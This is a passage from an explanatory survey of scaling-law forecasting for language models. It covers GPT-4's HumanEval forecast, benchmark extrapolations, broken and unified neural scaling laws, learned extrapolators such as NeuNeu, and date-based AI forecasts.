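Meanwhile, some developers were forecasting abilities without settling what emergence was. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Predicting these results is more demanding than forecasting loss on OpenAI's internal code, because the model's programs have to work.

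OpenAI worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, on which an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. In the simple model of Schaeffer and colleagues, an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, has accuracy p^L, so −log(accuracy) is L times the loss per token. If that loss follows a power law, so does −log(accuracy), with the same slope, and the apparent jump becomes a straight line on a log-log plot. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) later built on OpenAI's approach, adding a constant for the floor and allowing the model several attempts at each problem.

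The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI divided the problems into groups by difficulty and published its forecast for the third-easiest group, where it could measure the pass rates of several smaller models accurately. That forecast was very accurate, and the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

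OpenAI's report also gives an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A power law fitted to the earlier models would have predicted further decline, and so would a BNSL if all its fitted points came from before the turn. Both this case and the successful HumanEval forecast are consistent with the addition experiment, since the accuracy of the forecast depended on whether the small models already showed the trend that GPT-4 would follow.

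In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) collected a series of posts, begun in 2020, that used public data to forecast how language models would score on common benchmarks. He plotted the scores against estimates of each model's loss and extrapolated them with sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise from chance to a maximum score.

When GPT-4 appeared, Finnveden could check his extrapolations on only four of more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions, fell short of it on two other benchmarks and matched it on the fourth. On average, it was on the trend. Finnveden had to use an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute to place it on the graph, and he described the extrapolation as very noisy. Models were already close to the maximum score on all four benchmarks, so the comparison gave little information about abilities that had yet to appear.

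Caballero wrote that sigmoids did not extrapolate accurately and that Finnveden should use a BNSL instead. A standard sigmoid is symmetrical, so a model's early progress away from chance determines how quickly it will approach the maximum. In a BNSL, the slope after a break is a separate constant, which has to be estimated from later data.

Finnveden thought it plausible that early progress was of little use for predicting late progress, but he considered his data much too noisy for the method. As he understood it, he would have to extend the last straight segment on a log-log plot, and he didn't trust a line through the last few points. He suggested fitting a power law to all the scores above about 50% instead. Caballero referred him to the paper's instructions for fitting, but neither of them posted a BNSL fit to the benchmarks, so the exchange provided no test of which formula would have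 done better.

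## Predicting capabilities across many tasks and variables, 2024 to 2026

Finnveden could check his forecasts on only four benchmarks. From 2024, several groups tested downstream forecasts on many more tasks, using families of models whose training they controlled or knew in detail. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted a large model's loss from its compute and its ratio of data to parameters, then converted the loss L into a share of wrong answers with the formula

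error = ε − k e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants to fit. On this curve, equal reductions in loss bring larger and larger reductions in error. From experiments that took a twentieth of the compute, they forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point.

The word "reliably" in the title applies to that average. Gadre and colleagues warned that individual tasks can be difficult to predict. They chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with about 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This rule excluded any task on which the small models had not yet begun to improve, the kind of task on which Wei and colleagues had found emergent abilities.

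### The other 29 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 downstream tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to follow.

Lourie and colleagues looked for simple trends, meaning a straight line after some transformation of the loss, such as the exponential used by Gadre and colleagues. They cited BNSL when discussing breaks but did not fit one, so the 39% does not estimate how often the best available method would work. A BNSL could follow many of the curves that jump or reverse, provided the fitted points reached the break, but it could not help with a task that has no trend. The 28 also include tasks on which larger models do steadily worse, which may be as easy to extrapolate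 as steady improvement.

Their other findings are a problem for any formula that predicts performance from loss. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure the loss of all of them on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared how well models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, RedPajama looked like the better training text, because its models reached good scores at a higher loss. When they measured loss on computer code, C4 looked better, even though the models and their scores were the same.

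Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second set of models, and three behaved differently. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in the first set but followed a clean trend in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of loss, a fault of the experiment that a wider range of models would fix. Lourie and colleagues describe downstream scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice", but think better techniques for measuring and fitting the curves may overcome the difficulties.

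Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues made one such attempt at Apple at the end of that year, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They predicted accuracy Q on 12 popular benchmarks directly from training compute C, without predicting the loss first, using −log Q = A/C^α. OpenAI had extrapolated much the same quantity for GPT-4's programming results. A power law in −log Q is an S-shaped curve in accuracy. For example, if −log Q halves with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy that starts at 1% rises to 10%, then to 32%, 56% and 75%.

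Krajewski and colleagues compared this power law with a one-break BNSL by predicting the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any model used in the fits. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the power law and 2.5 for BNSL, despite BNSL's four extra constants, and each did better on six benchmarks. BNSL's error was much smaller on the task of predicting the last word of a passage (0.4 points against 2.6) and much larger on easy science questions (5.6 against 1.9). The models had already begun to improve on these benchmarks, and the power-law fit left out every run that scored within five points of chance, so the comparison did not test whether either formula could predict where a curve would begin to rise.

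### Equal loss and equal capabilities

A strong argument for forecasting through loss comes from Du and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same text to the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Drawing on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, expect models with equal loss to have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, even if the models differ in architecture, training settings or tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). They checked this for two transformer designs that differ in where they place the layers that keep the network's internal values in a stable range. On several tasks, both designs followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

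This helps a developer choose between designs without knowing what the capabilities are. If one design reaches every level of loss with less compute, it also reaches every capability with less compute. But the rule doesn't predict which capabilities a lower loss will bring, just as Du and colleagues could not have located their threshold from the flat scores at losses above it. Lourie and Cho also worked on the 39% finding, so they knew about this gap, and they describe equal-loss models as having the same capabilities "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

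Even the loss is hard to forecast far ahead from very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the scaling law for models of 4 to 34 million parameters did not appear when the researchers tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and it became accurate only with 256. Independent estimates of the law agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the constant for the minimum loss varied widely between samples. In the extrapolated curves, the design that had done worse in every test eventually overtook the other if each had its own minimum, but not if they shared one. The researchers relied on the curves near the data and chose the design that was ahead there.

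### A broken power law in several variables

All these methods describe a model's scale by one or two numbers, such as its loss or compute, and the original BNSL allows only one. A developer actually chooses the number of parameters, the amount of data, the number of training steps and many settings besides. In May 2026 Caballero, Krueger and Rish, joined by Priyank Jaini of Google DeepMind, proposed a formula in which all of these can vary at once. They call it a unified neural scaling law (UNSL), and *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* builds it up from a multi-variable version of BNSL. For two variables, parameters N and data D, and one break, that version is

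y = b N^(−p) D^(−q) × (1 + (N^r D^s / d)^(1/f))^(−f)

When N^r D^s is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and y is approximately b N^(−p) D^(−q). With logarithmic axes for N, D and y, this is a sloping plane. When N^r D^s is far above d, the formula approaches b d N^(−(p+r)) D^(−(q+s)), which is a second plane with a different slope. The planes meet where N^r D^s = d, and f again sets how sharply the surface bends there.

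With two variables, the break is therefore a line across the surface instead of a point. With three it is a plane, and the general term is a hyperbreak. If r and s are both 1 and d is 10^18, a model with 100 million parameters reaches the break at 10 billion tokens, while a model with 1 billion parameters reaches it at 1 billion tokens. Someone who varied only model size would find the break at a different place for each dataset size and might think these were unrelated breaks.

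If D stays fixed while N grows, the factor N^(−p) in a product of powers shrinks towards zero, so the formula predicts a perfect model however little data there is. UNSL fixes this with bottleneck terms, each of which depends on a single variable. A term such as B D^(−β) stays the same as the model grows, so it limits how good the result can be with that much data. Keeping only the bottleneck terms and adding a constant for the minimum gives a + A N^(−α) + B D^(−β), the formula DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

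UNSL also needs upper limits, since a classifier that has learned nothing cannot do much worse than guessing. It combines a quantity R with an upper limit A as 1/(1/R + 1/A). When R and A differ greatly, the result is close to the smaller one.

The remaining terms increase the error. One represents overfitting, which matters when a model trains on the same data more than once. The others represent hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) with harmful values, such as a learning rate so large that each update overshoots. In both cases, UNSL adds a rising power to a falling one, as in b x^(−c) + g x^h. This sum is a BNSL with one break, whose sharpness is determined entirely by how much the slope changes, so there is one fewer constant to estimate. Caballero and his co-authors report that changes of direction in their experiments always seemed to take this form.

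If that holds generally, reversals should be easier to foresee. With c + h = 1, the rising term adds 10% to the curve at a tenth of the scale where the two terms are equal. Averaging over seeds could reveal an effect of that size, whereas a sharp BNSL break is practically undetectable that far in advance. But when the slope changes by much more, the reversal is also sharp and can't be detected early in this way.

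### Testing the unified formula

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* tests the UNSL formula on 23 image tasks and 9 language tasks, fitting it to results for some combinations of the variables and predicting results for others at larger scale. The paper compares UNSL with the Chinchilla formula, an extension of that formula for repeated data, and three simplified versions of UNSL. UNSL was the most accurate on 14 of the image tasks (61%) and 8 of the language tasks (89%). The table gives the extrapolation error (RMSLE) for the three tasks with three variables: model size, training-set size, and the number of training steps or tokens processed.

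| Task | Chinchilla formula for repeated data | Multi-variable BNSL alone | Plus bottlenecks and a minimum | Plus ceilings and hyperparameter terms | Full UNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| ImageNet | 0.254 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Language | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

The first column makes UNSL look too good on images, because the repeated-data formula was designed for language-model loss and its forecast, off by nearly 30%, is easy to beat. The comparison with the stripped-down versions is more informative. Given enough breaks, the multi-variable BNSL can approximate any continuous surface, as can the full UNSL, so the gain must come from building in the right structure rather than from greater flexibility. This partly answers the old complaint that BNSL fits well only because it has so many constants. In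 a further test, which varied the learning rate, the spread of the initial parameters and the number of steps, UNSL and a simpler version had the same number of constants. UNSL's extrapolation error was 0.051, against 0.081 for the simpler version.

UNSL was not always the most accurate. For the larger MLP-Mixer model on bird species, its error was 0.026, nearly twice that of the multi-variable BNSL. The paper also plots accurate extrapolations for reinforcement learning, batch size, and the error rate on a mathematics competition as models write longer chains of reasoning. As in 2022, the formula's inventors did all the fitting. Lee and colleagues had much less success with BNSL than its inventors did, so a test of UNSL by another group would be useful.

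The extra variables do not remove the limit on foreseeing sharp breaks. The paper examines this with sparse parity, a task in which a network sees 40 bits and must work out whether an odd number of four of them are ones, without being told which four. Networks learning this task are known to show no visible progress for the first few hundred steps and then improve suddenly. Caballero and his co-authors extrapolated the curve accurately after averaging more than 100 seeds at each point. But even with simulated noise-free data, like those for four-digit addition, they could extrapolate past a hyperbreak only if they had fitted points close enough to it.

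However, a hyperbreak runs across a whole surface, so training runs can get close to it from several directions, some of which may require less compute than others. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a break depends more strongly on data than on model size (s larger than r in the formula above), a small model trained for a long time could reach it with less compute than a large model trained briefly. A developer could then observe the break in the small model and predict where larger models will reach it. If the break depends equally on data and model size, every route requires the same compute.

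### Learning to extrapolate

UNSL builds more knowledge about training into the formula, while two other groups trained neural networks to extrapolate scaling curves. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial curves, many with random breaks, and trained a network to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. The network outputs a range of probable values, which is useful because a flat curve may mean that a model has stopped improving or that it hasn't started, and a single best-fit line can show only one of these possibilities.

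The network was more accurate than BNSL on most of the data. Its average error was about 30% lower than BNSL's on the image benchmark and on double descent, and nearly three-quarters lower on the language-model curves, where BNSL had done badly. BNSL did better on machine translation, whose curves are simple. The results also support the idea behind BNSL, since adding random breaks to the artificial curves cut the network's error on the image benchmark from 0.038 to 0.032.

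The uncertainty ranges make little allowance for a falling curve that is about to bend. Lee and colleagues judged unexpected future breaks "inherently too difficult to predict", so when an artificial curve with breaks only went downward, they always cut it after its last break. The network therefore never trained on a falling curve with a break still to come. They also assumed that rising error eventually falls again. That is right for double descent, but Caballero's original worry was about harmful traits that get worse with scale, and for those the assumption could make forecasts too optimistic.

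In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called NeuNeu on real accuracy curves for 66 tasks from each of 144 public training runs. NeuNeu predicts the accuracies in the last 80% of a new run from those in the first 20% and the model's probabilities for individual tokens of a validation text. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic (S-shaped) functions of loss. It did as well on 13 tasks left out of its training.

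Hu and colleagues also tested a BNSL that predicted accuracy from loss. Its error averaged 3.5 points over the ten benchmarks they list, about the same as for the logistic curves and roughly twice NeuNeu's 1.8. BNSL had the lowest error on BoolQ, by 0.1 points. It had the advantage of being given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. Its disadvantage was that they fitted it only to old runs, whereas NeuNeu's input included the start of the new run. This disadvantage mattered most for unfamiliar model families, on which the errors of BNSL and the logistic curves were around four times as large as on runs that differed only in their seed. Caballero and colleagues had normally fitted BNSL to the early part of the curve they wanted to extend.

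Most of NeuNeu's advantage came from those early accuracies. A version without any loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves, and the token probabilities supplied the rest. NeuNeu's ranges were also fairly accurate, as those meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. But Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers. NeuNeu also needs early results from the run it is predicting, which a developer deciding whether to pay for a much larger model does not yet have.

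### Forecasts by date

The best-known AI forecasts of this period were about dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast that AI would complete six-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 looked on track.

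Todd gives two main reasons for his misses. Progress sped up in 2024, but he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how much a small early gain, such as a rise from 2% to 4%, matters on a logarithmic scale. Shorter-term forecasts could be very accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

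A forecast like Todd's requires an estimate of how large the x-axis value will be on a given date, which a scaling curve does not provide and which depends on investment and chip supply. It also has to allow for changes in method. Todd's list of what drives progress includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when a model answers, and better software for running models as agents. A scaling curve normally assumes that the method stays the same as scale grows, so if the method improves, the old curve no longer applies, even if it was perfectly accurate for the old method.

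Todd's 32% is therefore not a test of BNSL, because nobody in his comparison had fitted a BNSL to FrontierMath scores. To run such a test, a developer would need to fit one to scores from a family of models that differ only in scale, with enough of the smaller models already solving some of the problems, and publish the forecast before testing the largest.
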